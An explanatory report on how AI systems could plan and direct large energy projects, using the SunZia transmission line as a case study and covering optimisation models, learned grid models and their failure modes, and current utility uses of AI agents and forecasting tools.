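# How AI systems could plan and direct large energy and resource projects, and who would control them

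## What does it mean for an AI to plan or direct an energy project?

Large energy projects include power stations, dams, mines and power lines between regions. Each requires many choices about what to build, where, when and in what order. An AI planner is any AI system that makes or proposes such choices. Until recently, people made nearly all of these choices, using computers for the arithmetic. AI systems now draft some of the studies behind them, and a few writers expect AI to do much more. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note, the research group Forethought argued that AI systems could end up directing industrial production as a whole.

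### SunZia from start to finish

SunZia, in the south-western United States, is a useful example because much of its paperwork is public and it has been through every stage except the last. The project connects a wind farm of about 3,650 megawatts in central New Mexico to a 550-mile transmission line that ends in south-central Arizona. Groom (2026) reported in *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* that it cost $11 billion and that development began in 2008.

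Someone first has to forecast a need. For the SunZia transmission line, the need arose from geography. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the West's public land, said in *SunZia Frequently Asked Questions for Record of Decision Notice of Availability* (2023) that the area around Corona, New Mexico, had more than 4,500 megawatts of wind potential and needed new lines to reach buyers in Arizona and California. Timing also matters. Millar, of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, notes in *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability* that the wind there often picks up in the late afternoon, just as California's solar output falls.

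Choosing the route was harder. Pattern Energy, the line's owner, reports in *SunZia Wind & Transmission Public Engagement* (2024) that a third of the land under the line is federal, about two fifths belongs to the two states and a quarter is private. According to Senator Martin Heinrich's office in *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, the Department of Defense accepted the preferred route in 2011 but withdrew its support a year later over concerns about missile tests at the White Sands range. A compromise in 2014 called for burying five miles of the line. Talks with the military continued, and the developer eventually moved that stretch out of the test area and across a national wildlife refuge.

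The Bureau had ruled out the refuge in 2013 because the deed to the land prohibits commercial uses. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision* (2023), the agency had not yet considered running the new line inside the strips that two older power lines already occupied. The original river crossing was also close to crane roosts, and Pattern Energy chose another after joining a study that tracked the birds. Audubon's *How Collaboration Helped Make SunZia Better for Birds* adds that the company redesigned parts of the Arizona route to span sensitive canyons. An AI planner with the 2013 map and rules might have found the best permissible route in an afternoon, but the project would probably have abandoned that route later.

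The project also needs detailed design. Substations raise the turbines' output in steps from 34.5 to 500 kilovolts, and a converter station then turns it into direct current at 525 kilovolts (American Society of Civil Engineers, *SunZia wind and transmission project brings sustainable power to southwest US*, 2025). Direct current loses less energy over long distances than alternating current.

The project needed separate approvals from many agencies and private landowners. The Bureau's approval, first given in 2015 and amended in May 2023, covers only the 174 miles or so on land it manages. New Mexico's utility regulator at one point dismissed the application for lack of detail about the route. For the 2023 amendment alone, the Bureau counted 835 comments in the first round of consultation and nine letters of protest in the last. It found valid issues in three of the letters and denied all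 three. Even with the Bureau's approval, construction could not begin until every other authorisation was in place.

Most of the financing came after the permits. In December 2023 Pattern Energy closed about $8.8 billion in loans and $2.25 billion in tax equity, capital that investors provide in return for tax benefits, as Saul reported in *The biggest clean energy project in U.S. history just raised $11 billion* (2023). By then the engineering consultancy DNV had spent more than a year and a half on the project's risks. According to DNV's account in *Wind to Wire*, lenders wanted detail on subjects ranging from human rights to biodiversity.

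Construction took under three years, from September 2023 to June 2026, and involved more than 2,000 jobs at its peak, according to Pattern Energy's *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026). Groom quotes Heinrich's complaint that getting to the right answer should take five or six years, not 17. If he is right, an AI could save time mostly in the years before construction, but much of that time went to negotiation, which faster engineering does little to shorten.

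CAISO now has operational control of the line. The federal land grant runs for 50 years and already requires the holder to take down the line and restore the ground when the grant ends for good. If the holder fails to do so, the government can claim money from a surety bond.

### Advise, decide, execute

People can hand any of these choices to an AI system at one of three levels. At the *advise* level, the AI recommends and a person chooses. At the *decide* level, the AI chooses, and people or other machines carry out the choice. At the *execute* level, the AI chooses and acts.

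In July 2026, the trade magazine POWER described an AI system that would advise grid operators. Siemens Energy and its partners have federal research funding for a prototype that will rank ways of switching grid equipment to relieve congested lines. Human operators are to review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and no control room depends on the prototype yet.

In a narrow sense, machines have made decisions on the grid for years. CAISO's *Section 34 Real-Time Market* (2013) set out a program that recalculates every five minutes how much each power plant should produce, and the plants follow its instructions. The 2026 edition still provides for real-time dispatch. AI also executes actions at a wind farm in Wyoming, where cameras using AI track approaching birds and stop a turbine if one flies too close, as BGR reported in *Eagles Kept Dying At These Wyoming Wind Farms*.

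An AI could have different levels of control over different parts of a project the size of SunZia. It could have sorted the 835 comments and drafted replies for the Bureau's staff, which is advice. It could have decided where crews built each tower inside the approved corridor. Cameras could halt turbines without human approval, while an official still signs the federal permit. "An AI planned it" could mean any of these things, though none of them describes how Pattern Energy worked.

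Researchers have proposed finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then asked which functions to automate as well as how far. They separated gathering and analysis of information from decision and action. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, observer.

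Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable system can still be required to ask before every step, so improving an AI does not in itself determine how much authority it should have. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools a system can use. CAISO's dispatch program has a lot of autonomy because it runs around the clock, but it has almost no agency in this sense because it cannot move a power line.

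The distinction between advising and deciding is less clear than the definitions imply. If an AI compares ten thousand routes and shows an official only the best five, it has already made most of the choice.

### Optimisers, forecasters and agents

The label "AI planner" can cover very different programs. A numerical optimiser searches for the choice that makes some quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible within a set of constraints. CAISO's dispatch program is one, though many engineers would not call it AI. A typical planning use is deciding how big a transmission line to build for a given wind farm. WECC, the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, lists an accepted rating of 3,000 megawatts for SunZia's line, well below the turbines' combined capacity. A smaller line can make sense because it costs less and hundreds of turbines rarely all run at full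 power at once.

A machine-learned forecaster fits patterns in past records to estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow afternoon's wind at Corona. It doesn't make decisions, but an optimiser may use its estimate as an input. A forecasting error can then cause a bad decision without anyone noticing that the decision depended on the forecast.

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself using software tools, which can include optimisers and forecasters. The agent in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) takes requests in ordinary English, such as a request to find how much demand a network can bear before it fails. It sends scenarios to existing software that computes how power flows through the lines.

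The division of labour matters because a language model can produce a schedule that reads well but is physically impossible. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a strict rule that the model interprets the request and calls the tools, a trusted solver does the computing, and a separate check must pass before any number reaches the operator. In a comparison on the same data for scheduling electric car charging, the agent with a solver matched the mathematical optimum, while the language model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet. On the harder job of repairing grid models that break their operating limits after equipment fails, the agent fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations by 52.3%. A reliable solver gets the calculations right, but it does not make the agent good at choosing which repair to try.

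### Power, energy and the ladder of scale

Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy adds up over time, so a wind farm running at 3,650 megawatts for one hour produces 3,650 megawatt-hours. People often confuse the two. For example, Heinrich's office writes of SunZia delivering megawatts "of energy".

The difference has consequences for any plan. Pattern Energy reckons that SunZia can supply about one million American homes, while DNV puts it at more than three million. At full output for a whole year the wind farm would produce about 32 million megawatt-hours, and at roughly 10.5 megawatt-hours per home that does come to three million. Wind does not blow like that. At a third of full output, which is ordinary for a wind farm, the answer is one million. (DNV may simply have turned people into homes, since Pattern Energy (2023) spoke of power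 for 3 million Americans.)

Proposals for AI-directed energy projects range over so many sizes that it helps to set them on one ladder.

| Source or use of power | Watts | Multiple of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| A large power station (1 gigawatt) | 10⁹ | |
| Three Gorges in China, the largest dam by capacity | 2.25 × 10¹⁰ | about 22 |
| World energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 850 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
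| The Sun's whole output | about 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 2 billion |

The world figure comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which put total supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. This is more than the energy people put to use, because it includes the energy in fuel that ends up as waste heat.

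In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified possible civilisations by how much power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses roughly as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts, which sets Type I at 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity is at about 0.73, and because the scale is logarithmic, it would need about 500 times as much power to reach Type I. A Dyson swarm, a hypothetical multitude of solar collectors orbiting a star, would be a Type II project.

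### Assets that outlast the people who approve them

Dams, power stations and major transmission lines commonly last 30 to 100 years. The Bureau of Land Management gives SunZia's line a useful life of up to 75 years. An American president's term is four years and a senator's is six. The Obama administration put SunZia on a list for faster review in 2011 and approved it in 2015. The Biden administration approved the revised route, and the line opened under President Trump, whose administration was by then slowing permits for wind.

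SunZia's 50-year land grant dates from 2016, so it should expire around 2066, when the line will be 40 years old and may be usable for another 35. The owner must then apply for renewal to keep it running, which gives future officials a real chance to reconsider. But Pattern Energy expects to pay $1.3 billion to local governments, schools and landowners over the first 30 years, and people who have come to rely on that income will want the line to stay. A choice is locked in when later decision-makers cannot reverse it, or can do so only at very high cost. SunZia is a mild case, because somebody has to pay for taking the line down.

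Long timelines also make it hard to tell whether a planner is any good. A dispatch program that runs every five minutes produces about 105,000 results a year, so engineers can quickly see when it makes mistakes. A program that chose routes for transmission lines like SunZia would take a decade or two to produce one result, and most of the people judging that result would not have been involved in the decision to rely on the program.

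Should people delegate such large, long-term choices to AI systems at all? Where they do, who keeps the authority to approve, change or stop a plan?

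## How does a computer turn a goal into an energy plan?

Before a computer can plan for a goal such as cheap and reliable electricity, somebody must restate the goal as quantities to choose, a total to minimise and limits to respect. For electricity, planners usually do this with a capacity expansion model, an optimisation used to choose which power plants, transmission lines and storage to build over future years. The World Bank's *Mathematical formulation* (2023) sets out the bank's own model. The National Renewable Energy Lab's *Regional Energy Deployment System (ReEDS) Model Documentation* (2025) describes one that estimates which plants and lines the United States will build, and where.

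The method, now called linear programming, is older than the electronic computer. In 1938 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was advising the Soviet government's Laboratory of the Plywood Trust, which wanted to allocate raw materials to maximise output. According to Econlib, he saw that this meant maximising a linear function subject to many constraints. In a linear function, each term is a fixed number times a quantity, so doubling the quantity doubles the term. Kantorovich shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics with Tjalling Koopmans for this work.

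### Choices, costs and limits

Decision variables are the quantities the computer can choose. The model of the Texas grid in *Evaluating the Impact of Population Growth and Applying Decarbonization Regulations* (2025) has two kinds. Capacity decisions are how many megawatts of each kind of plant, battery and line to build or retire. Operating decisions are how much each plant generates in each hour, how much each battery charges and how much power each line carries.

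Write xⱼ for the capacity of plant type j and yⱼₜ for its output in hour t. The objective is then to

minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ Σₜ fⱼyⱼₜ

where cⱼ is the fixed cost of keeping one unit of capacity for a year, including a share of what it cost to build, and fⱼ is the running cost of one unit of output. Three constraints do most of the work:

- Plants meet demand dₜ in every hour: Σⱼ yⱼₜ ≥ dₜ
- No plant produces more than its available capacity: 0 ≤ yⱼₜ ≤ aⱼₜxⱼ
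- Emissions over the year stay under a cap E: Σⱼ Σₜ eⱼyⱼₜ ≤ E

The factor aⱼₜ is the share of capacity that can run in that hour (zero for solar at midnight), and eⱼ is the emissions per unit of output. *A Tutorial on Multi-time Scale Optimization Models and Algorithms* (2025) gives the first two constraints in much the same form.

Real models add many more constraints. *Massachusetts' 2026 Clean Peak Standard Recalibration* (2026) tracks the charge in each battery through all 8,760 hours of the year and requires the battery to start and finish the year half full. Without that rule, the optimiser could start the year with a full battery and drain it, as if the energy were free. An annual emissions cap also links the hours, because burning gas in January leaves less of the allowance for December. *Contingency-Aware Nodal Optimal Power Investments with High Temporal Resolution* (2025) lets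 the optimiser divide the allowance among the weeks, after which it can work on each week separately.

Most models also allow some demand to go unmet, at a high price. *An Optimized Expansion Auction Integrating Energy, Flexibility, and Network Constraints* (2026) uses the usual name for this price, the value of lost load. If the price is set too low, the cheapest plan includes blackouts.

### A worked example

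Suppose a region uses a constant 1 gigawatt of power, and each year has 4,380 hours of day and 4,380 hours of night. The region can build gas plants, which cost $80 a year per kilowatt of capacity plus $50 for every megawatt-hour they generate. It can also build solar farms, which cost $50 a year per kilowatt of capacity and nothing to run. Solar farms generate half their capacity by day and nothing at night.

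Only gas runs at night, so every plan needs 1 gigawatt of it. The remaining choice is whether to burn gas by day as well. One gigawatt of solar costs $50 million a year and produces 2.19 million megawatt-hours. That is about $22.80 per megawatt-hour, less than half the price of the gas it replaces. Two gigawatts of solar cover all daytime demand, and a third would produce power nobody could use.

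| Yearly cost | Gas alone | 1 GW gas, 2 GW solar |
|---|---|---|
| Gas capacity | $80 million | $80 million |
| Solar capacity | none | $100 million |
| Gas fuel | $438 million | $219 million |
| Total | $518 million | $399 million |

The solution also gives each constraint a shadow price, which is the amount the lowest achievable cost changes when that limit moves by one unit. If daytime demand rose by 1 megawatt, the region would build 2 more megawatts of solar for $100,000 a year, or $22.8 per megawatt-hour. One more megawatt at night would need $80,000 of gas capacity and $219,000 of fuel, or $68.3 per megawatt-hour. A factory that moved its work from night to day would therefore save the system about $45 per megawatt-hour. Multiplying each shadow price by the corresponding demand gives $100 million for the day and $299 million for the night, which add up to the cost of the whole plan,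 as they always do in linear programming.

A cap on emissions also has a shadow price. Suppose that fuel costs $20 instead of $50 and that gas power emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly what an efficient plant emits. Gas alone is then the cheapest option, costing $255 million and emitting 3.5 million tonnes a year. Capping emissions at half that level brings back the 2 gigawatts of solar and raises the annual cost to $268 million, so each tonne avoided costs about $7. No plan can meet a lower cap without blackouts, because the region still needs gas at night.

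Koopmans recalled in his Nobel lecture that Kantorovich first called these prices "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". They are objective only in that anyone who starts from the same inputs will get the same prices.

### Whoever sets the assumptions largely sets the plan

If gas fuel costs less than about $22.8 per megawatt-hour, the best plan has no solar. The change is abrupt, from 2 gigawatts of solar at $23 to none at $22. An official who wanted a particular answer could get it by slightly changing the fuel forecast, without tampering with the optimiser.

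The list of permitted technologies matters just as much. The example left out batteries. With 4 gigawatts of solar and a lossless battery big enough to supply 1 gigawatt through a 12-hour night, the region could run without gas. At the original fuel price, this plan would be the cheapest if the battery cost less than $199 million a year. A reader who saw only the $399 million result couldn't tell whether batteries had been too expensive or had been left off the list.

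The same happens in full-sized studies. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plan electricity systems in four countries. The agents' plans for Brazil in 2035 contain 120 gigawatts of wind power and no batteries, while the official plan has just under 50 gigawatts of wind and 6.6 of batteries. For South Africa, the agents planned about 6 gigawatts of wind, compared with 26 in the official plan. Both comparisons used an emissions ceiling from official sources. The differences therefore come from each study's own assumptions about weather, plant closures, available technologies and construction speed, and they do not prove either plan wrong.

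The choice of AI made hardly any difference to the cost of the plans. Lee and colleagues ran every scenario with two language models, each working once alone and once as a team of specialists. Within a scenario, the four plans differed in cost by at most 0.3%. Tightening the carbon cap for New York State in 2035, by contrast, raised the cost by 23.56%.

### Discounting

Builders pay for a power station years before it produces most of its output, so planners need a way to compare sums of money at different dates. They value a sum F due in n years at F / (1 + r)ⁿ today, where r is the discount rate. For example, $1 billion due in 50 years is valued at about $372 million today if the rate is 2%, and about $34 million if it is 7%.

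Suppose a dam will cost $1 billion to dismantle in 50 years, and a different design would avoid that cost for an extra $100 million now. A planner using a discount rate of 2% should choose the second design, and a planner using 7% should reject it. Supporters of a high rate argue that investors could earn a similar return elsewhere and that borrowing is expensive. Supporters of a low rate argue that the people who will pay for the dismantling count as much as those who pay for the dam. The optimiser requires a rate to compare the designs, but it cannot determine which rate is right.

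The rate also affects the fixed costs in the objective. A solar farm that costs $620 per kilowatt to build and lasts 30 years works out at $50 per kilowatt a year when r is 7%, and $28 when r is 2%. At the lower rate, solar would stay in the worked example's plan unless gas fuel fell below about $12.6 per megawatt-hour. Lee and colleagues used 10% for South Africa, which may well reflect the cost of capital there. Such a high rate favours plants that are cheap to build but expensive to run.

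### Planning for an uncertain future

All of this treats the future as known. In practice, someone has to decide on the solar farm before learning the price of gas in 2045. A stochastic model handles this in two stages. The planner commits to a set of investments x, then one of many possible futures ω arrives, and the system runs as cheaply as it can with what exists. Kwon and Subramanyam (2026), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Large-Scale Capacity Expansion Planning under Uncertainty*, write the problem as

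minimise c·x + E[Q(x, ω)]

where Q is the running cost in a given future and E is the average over all of them, weighted by probability. A robust model ignores the probabilities and looks for the plan whose worst case is least bad.

Stochastic and robust models can produce different plans. Suppose there is an 80% chance that gas fuel will cost $10 per megawatt-hour and a 20% chance that it will cost $50. The average is $18, so the stochastic model's plan includes no solar and has an expected cost of about $238 million a year. The robust model's plan is based only on the $50 case and includes 2 gigawatts of solar. It costs $21 million a year more on average, but its worst year costs $399 million instead of $518 million. Someone has to decide how much to pay for that protection, and someone has to estimate the 20% probability.

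Uncertainty also makes the problem enormous. A model with 50 zones, ten kinds of plant, ten investment dates and 100 possible futures, each simulated for 8,760 hours, has more than four billion hourly output values to choose. Planners therefore simplify their models. According to Kwon and Subramanyam, the software that transmission operators commonly use often simulates single hours instead of continuous periods. This can produce badly flawed plans. In the worked example, a model that simulated only noon would build 2 gigawatts of solar and no gas, leaving the region without power every evening.

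Two other features make the computation harder. First, some projects, such as dams, must be built whole or not at all. The South African data that Lee and colleagues used include 31 possible lines between regions, which gives more than two billion combinations if each line is either built whole or left out. Second, power in an alternating-current (AC) grid follows nonlinear equations. Finding the cheapest way to run generators under those equations is a problem called AC optimal power flow. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Engineers often use a linear approximation instead, called DC even though the grid is still AC. It is fast, but it ignores changes in voltage and losses in the lines.

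### Learned models of the grid

AI can help by replacing the slowest calculations with quick estimates. Kwon and Subramanyam calculated the running costs of many sample investment plans and trained a model to predict the running cost of any other plan. The optimiser then used these predictions instead of the full simulation. On a reduced version of a European planning model, the resulting plan came within 2% of the best possible cost. On a large version the gap was 8%, which would be $4 billion on a $50 billion programme, but the plan was still better than the one a standard method found in the same computing time.

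Other models estimate the physics itself. A conventional power-flow solver guesses the voltage at every node of the grid, calculates the mismatch between supply and demand there, corrects the guess and repeats until the mismatch is almost zero. This is reliable but slow when there are many cases. According to POWER, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a summit that a grid can have billions of plausible scenarios and that operators today analyse only a few.

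*GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that learns from a conventional solver. To create the training data, software takes a known grid, varies the demand and the properties of the lines, removes some equipment and runs the solver on each case. For a test grid with 118 nodes, 20 processor cores can produce about 200,000 solved cases in under 20 minutes. The network passes information between neighbouring nodes along the lines and produces a trial set of voltages. It then uses ordinary equations to calculate the flows that those voltages imply, and the remaining imbalance becomes an input to the next round. Training rewards answers that match the solver's and leave little imbalance.

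On grids of 2,000 and 10,000 nodes, the smallest version ran 28 to 29 times as fast as the conventional AC solver, but it was slower on a 14-node grid. Unlike a solver, the network stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the power balances.

### Where the learned models fail

These models are least reliable on grids and conditions that differ from their training data, which is a problem for planning because it involves changing the grid. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GENCO and two similar models, LUMINA and GridSFM. Adding a line reduced the accuracy of all three more than removing one. Even after extra training on the grid being tested, GENCO's errors near the change rose up to 5.5-fold when lines were removed and up to 20-fold when one was added, although they stayed below those of the DC approximation.

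Jolotia and Pareek offer an explanation based on the simplified DC equations. Removing a line can only weaken the electrical connections in a network, and any blend of weakened networks is still no stronger than the original. If a model is trained only on the original grid and versions with lines missing, its training data therefore contains nothing that resembles a strengthened grid.

Some of the failures would be hard to notice. LUMINA does not take the electrical properties of lines as an input, so it gave the same answer however long the testers made the lines. After one addition to a 2,000-node grid, GridSFM's estimate of generating cost was only 1.1% off. But its settings broke the limits on reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage, by nearly five times the permitted range at the generators closest to the addition. The model also kept producing answers when demand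 was so high that no valid answer existed.

Heavy demand causes trouble more generally. When Liu and colleagues compared many learned methods for optimal power flow, the average error of the top-ranked AC method rose from 0.306% to 87.063% after they moved it to a heavily loaded, congested version of the same grid. Learned methods also have difficulty with unfamiliar grids. Without extra training, GENCO's average imbalance on a new grid was 11.07 megawatts, compared with 2.30 for the DC approximation, but it did better than the approximation after training on 1,000 solved cases from that grid. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained models on three small grids together, but the models still fell short on an unseen 500-node grid. Randomly varying the line properties during training improved results by up to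 54.6% for one model.

The accuracy needed depends on the job. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), no prediction met the feasibility tolerances, but the tolerance for power balance was very strict, equivalent to about 100 watts. A planner sorting thousands of rough options could accept much larger errors, but a control room could not because, as *LUMINA* (2026) points out, even an occasional broken limit can trip protective equipment and start a wider failure.

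It is safer to use the learned model for a first guess and let a conventional solver finish the calculation. *GridSFM* (2026) reports that this cut the solver's work on a 2,000-node Texas grid by a factor of up to 7.6. A poor guess can still prevent the solver from reaching an answer, but the engineer will know that it failed.

### Agents that run the study

Someone has to prepare the inputs for optimisers and grid models, run them in the right order and interpret the output. Language-model agents are beginning to do this work. The agent in *Grid-Mind* (2026) reads a plain-English request to connect a plant, extracts the plant's location, size and type, and runs up to five tools in succession. These steps begin an interconnection study, the engineering check made before a new plant or large user may connect to the grid.

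In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) describe their company's agent, which carries a power system study through to the final report. It scored 99.9% on 519 engineering tasks, while no language model without tools scored above 41%. An answer earned full credit only if the record showed that the agent had run the right study on the right version of the grid. General-purpose coding agents also did well overall, but less well on large networks. Of 109 tasks on networks with more than 2,000 nodes, Codex CLI passed 90 and Claude Code 74, while the company's own system passed 108.

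Each of those tasks was a single study. The company separately asked its agent to design grid reinforcements for new projects, first alone and then with an optimiser. Both approaches removed every overload the projects caused, but using the optimiser cut costs by between 33% and 67% across five cases. For one 700-megawatt project, the agent's own design cost $395 million, more than twice the $166 million cost of the design made with the optimiser.

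The agents in Lee and colleagues' study went further and ran whole planning loops. They set bounds on what the optimiser could build, read its results, checked the plan against models of local distribution lines, revised it and decided when to stop. In one Texas run, removing a line upgrade cut the cost by 0.22% but left voltage too low for three hours of the year, so the agents put the upgrade back. All 40 main runs ended with a plan that passed the checks. Nobody has compared the agents with a fixed sequence of the same steps, so it is unclear how much the agents' own decisions contributed.

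The agents also started from data that experts had prepared. Their plans assume that every new plant is available immediately, so they leave out getting permits, arranging loans and scheduling construction, which made up most of the work SunZia's developers did over 17 years.

The agents could not override the carbon cap, because the optimiser enforced it as a fixed limit, but they could decide which technologies the optimiser could consider. In the worked example, ruling out solar would add $119 million a year to the cost. The optimiser would still correctly report that it had found the cheapest plan, because it would compare only plans without solar.

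## What do AI systems already plan and run in energy and mining?

In research, AI agents have planned whole electricity systems, but utilities give them narrower jobs, mostly checking applications and preparing data for engineering studies. AI has more freedom in running existing equipment, where mistakes tend to be small and show up quickly. Nearly all reports of gains come from the companies that sell or use the systems.

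### Interconnection studies

A long backlog gives American utilities a reason to try AI on interconnection studies. More than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in T&D World. Projects that started operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process.

FERC's *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a slide deck on the federal energy regulator's website, divides a traditional grid study into eight steps. Engineers define the scope, collect data, build the cases, run the simulations, look for violated limits, design fixes, write a report and send it for human approval. AI agents take over much of the routine work, while existing simulators still do the calculations.

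Duke Energy, which runs one of the largest utility grids in the country, uses agents in this way. It developed them with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which now offers them to other utilities. The agents use a utility's own grid models, scripts and engineering standards to prepare the data and run parts of the study in the simulation software that the utility's engineers already use. According to AWS, Duke has cut data preparation from about two weeks of manual work to hours. The agents carry out many steps by themselves, but Duke says its engineers make all the final engineering decisions.

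Two weeks is less than 1% of five years, so a developer would hardly notice the time saved in a single round. But engineers may have to prepare data several times for one project, and the time they save lets them take on more studies. Latitude Media's *Load growth is forcing lagging utilities to the cloud* reports a much larger saving for Duke, with the complete process cut from months to hours. The two-week figure is easier to believe because it refers to a specific task. AWS sells the service, and neither figure shows whether studies done with agents contain more or fewer mistakes.

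PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., uses AI one step earlier, when applications arrive. The tool, HyperQ, comes from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. Developers must show that they control the land, explain what they will build and confirm their financing. Some documents must be on company letterhead or signed in ink. HyperQ checks the applications and flags errors. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article that Google paid for, reports that the tool takes minutes to do checks that normally take weeks, on applications as long as 6,000 pages.

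The grid operator is more cautious. In its April announcement, PJM (2026) described HyperQ as helping staff find and assess the sections of documents that need further review, which is an advisory role. PJM expected shorter study times but had not measured them. The application window closed on 27 April with 811 proposals. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), published 14 weeks later, reported that 715 of them qualified for study. Checking an application evidently involves more than reading it, perhaps because developers need time to correct their papers.

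PJM plans to evaluate HyperQ during this first cycle of studies, which it expects to complete in 2028. Isolating the tool's effect will be hard because this is also the first full cycle under new rules that require developers to commit money early and prove they control their sites. Those rules should discourage speculative projects with or without AI. A fairer test would give staff HyperQ for a random half of the applications, then compare the hours spent and errors missed between the two halves.

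Some groups want PJM to automate the studies as well. The nonprofit RMI recommends software from Pearl Street and Nira Energy that could complete them in ten days, according to pv magazine's *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection* (2026). PJM's current process takes one to two years.

### Finding places for data centres

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is working on the earlier question of where a large new user should connect to the grid. Its GridSearch system uses a learned model of the grid to screen thousands of possible connection points for loads such as data centres. It then suggests places to consider, where connecting would cost less and cause less disruption, according to R&D World.

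Hamann, Brookhaven's chief AI scientist for this work, describes a test in *Grid Foundation Models (GridFM)* that added new loads in increments of 50 and 100 megawatts. The learned model made it possible to run 287 million power-flow calculations and rank the connection points. Hamann told the Genesis Mission summit in July 2026 that simulations for connecting data centres used to take months or years and now take minutes, with speedups of up to a thousandfold.

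That is far more than the speedup Puech and colleagues reported for GENCO, which Hamann's slides list as the latest model. The two figures may come from different hardware or comparisons. Faster simulation also shortens only part of a study. If simulation took up a tenth of a one-year study, making it a thousand times faster would save about five weeks.

GridSearch could be more useful for comparing many locations. Developers often learn what a connection will cost only after applying for a study, and they eventually withdrew 74% of the generation projects that PJM studied between 2020 and early 2026. If developers could rule out poor locations before applying, engineers would study fewer projects that are later withdrawn. Engineers would still need to check the best locations with a conventional solver, because learned models do worse on heavily loaded grids.

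A data centre site that works well for the grid may still cause problems for people living nearby. Newsday reports that officials in New York State and on Long Island, where Brookhaven is based, have tried to block data centres over noise, environmental damage and electricity bills.

GridSearch is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up American research with AI. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced 278 projects under the programme, several of them about running the grid. One, at the University of Utah, will study how data centres could shift their computing to times that suit the grid. Another, at the Electric Power Research Institute, will develop agents for local distribution networks. Nearly all the awards fund a first phase that tests whether an idea works, according to POWER.

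Brookhaven has since won $14.2 million for a three-year second phase, according to the American Public Power Association. The project aims to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, and two public utilities in New York are taking part. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced that it would work with AWS to test AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's research control room. These projects do not yet run any part of the public grid.

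### Forecasts for the Texas grid

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, uses machine learning in its daily work. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that run around the clock. One estimates how much energy the state's batteries will hold over the coming hours and days. The other estimates demand from large customers that can quickly cut their consumption, such as cryptocurrency mines.

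Both tools retrain each morning on the previous ten days of data and update their forecasts every hour, averaging the predictions of several models. In a typical week, the battery forecast was off by 6.2% on average. The forecast for flexible users was off by 6.6% on average, but by 16%, or about 449 megawatts, between 4 and 7 in the evening. That is as much as a medium-sized gas plant produces, at a time of day when solar output is often falling. Flexible users may be harder to predict then because many of them respond to high prices.

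ERCOT made these measurements itself, and they are more informative than most vendors' figures because they show when the tool performs poorly. They do not include the error of a simpler method, so it is impossible to tell how much machine learning improves the forecasts. The forecasts are only advisory.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors came from bad data entering the program that dispatches power plants every five minutes. The existing checks were slow, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

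ERCOT said it was not using machine learning more widely because much of its data was incomplete or scattered across departments, few of its staff were trained to build models, and grid security standards limited its use of cloud computing. Duke and Brookhaven rely on cloud computing for their agents and models.

In April 2026, *Approval of the Company's Strategic Plan for AI* (Tirupati, 2026) set out three generative AI applications that ERCOT wanted to introduce that year. One would help connect new power plants, another would review studies for large users, and the third would help staff in the control centre. ERCOT needs these tools because requests to connect large users in Texas had reached about 410 gigawatts in March, several times the state's peak demand.

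The same presentation includes a rare outside assessment, in which the consultancy KPMG rated ERCOT's management of data and AI at 1.6 out of 5, with the summary "AI ahead of guardrails". KPMG assessed the organisation and did not test the accuracy of any tool. ERCOT is aiming for 4.6 in 2027 or later.

### China's plans and first systems

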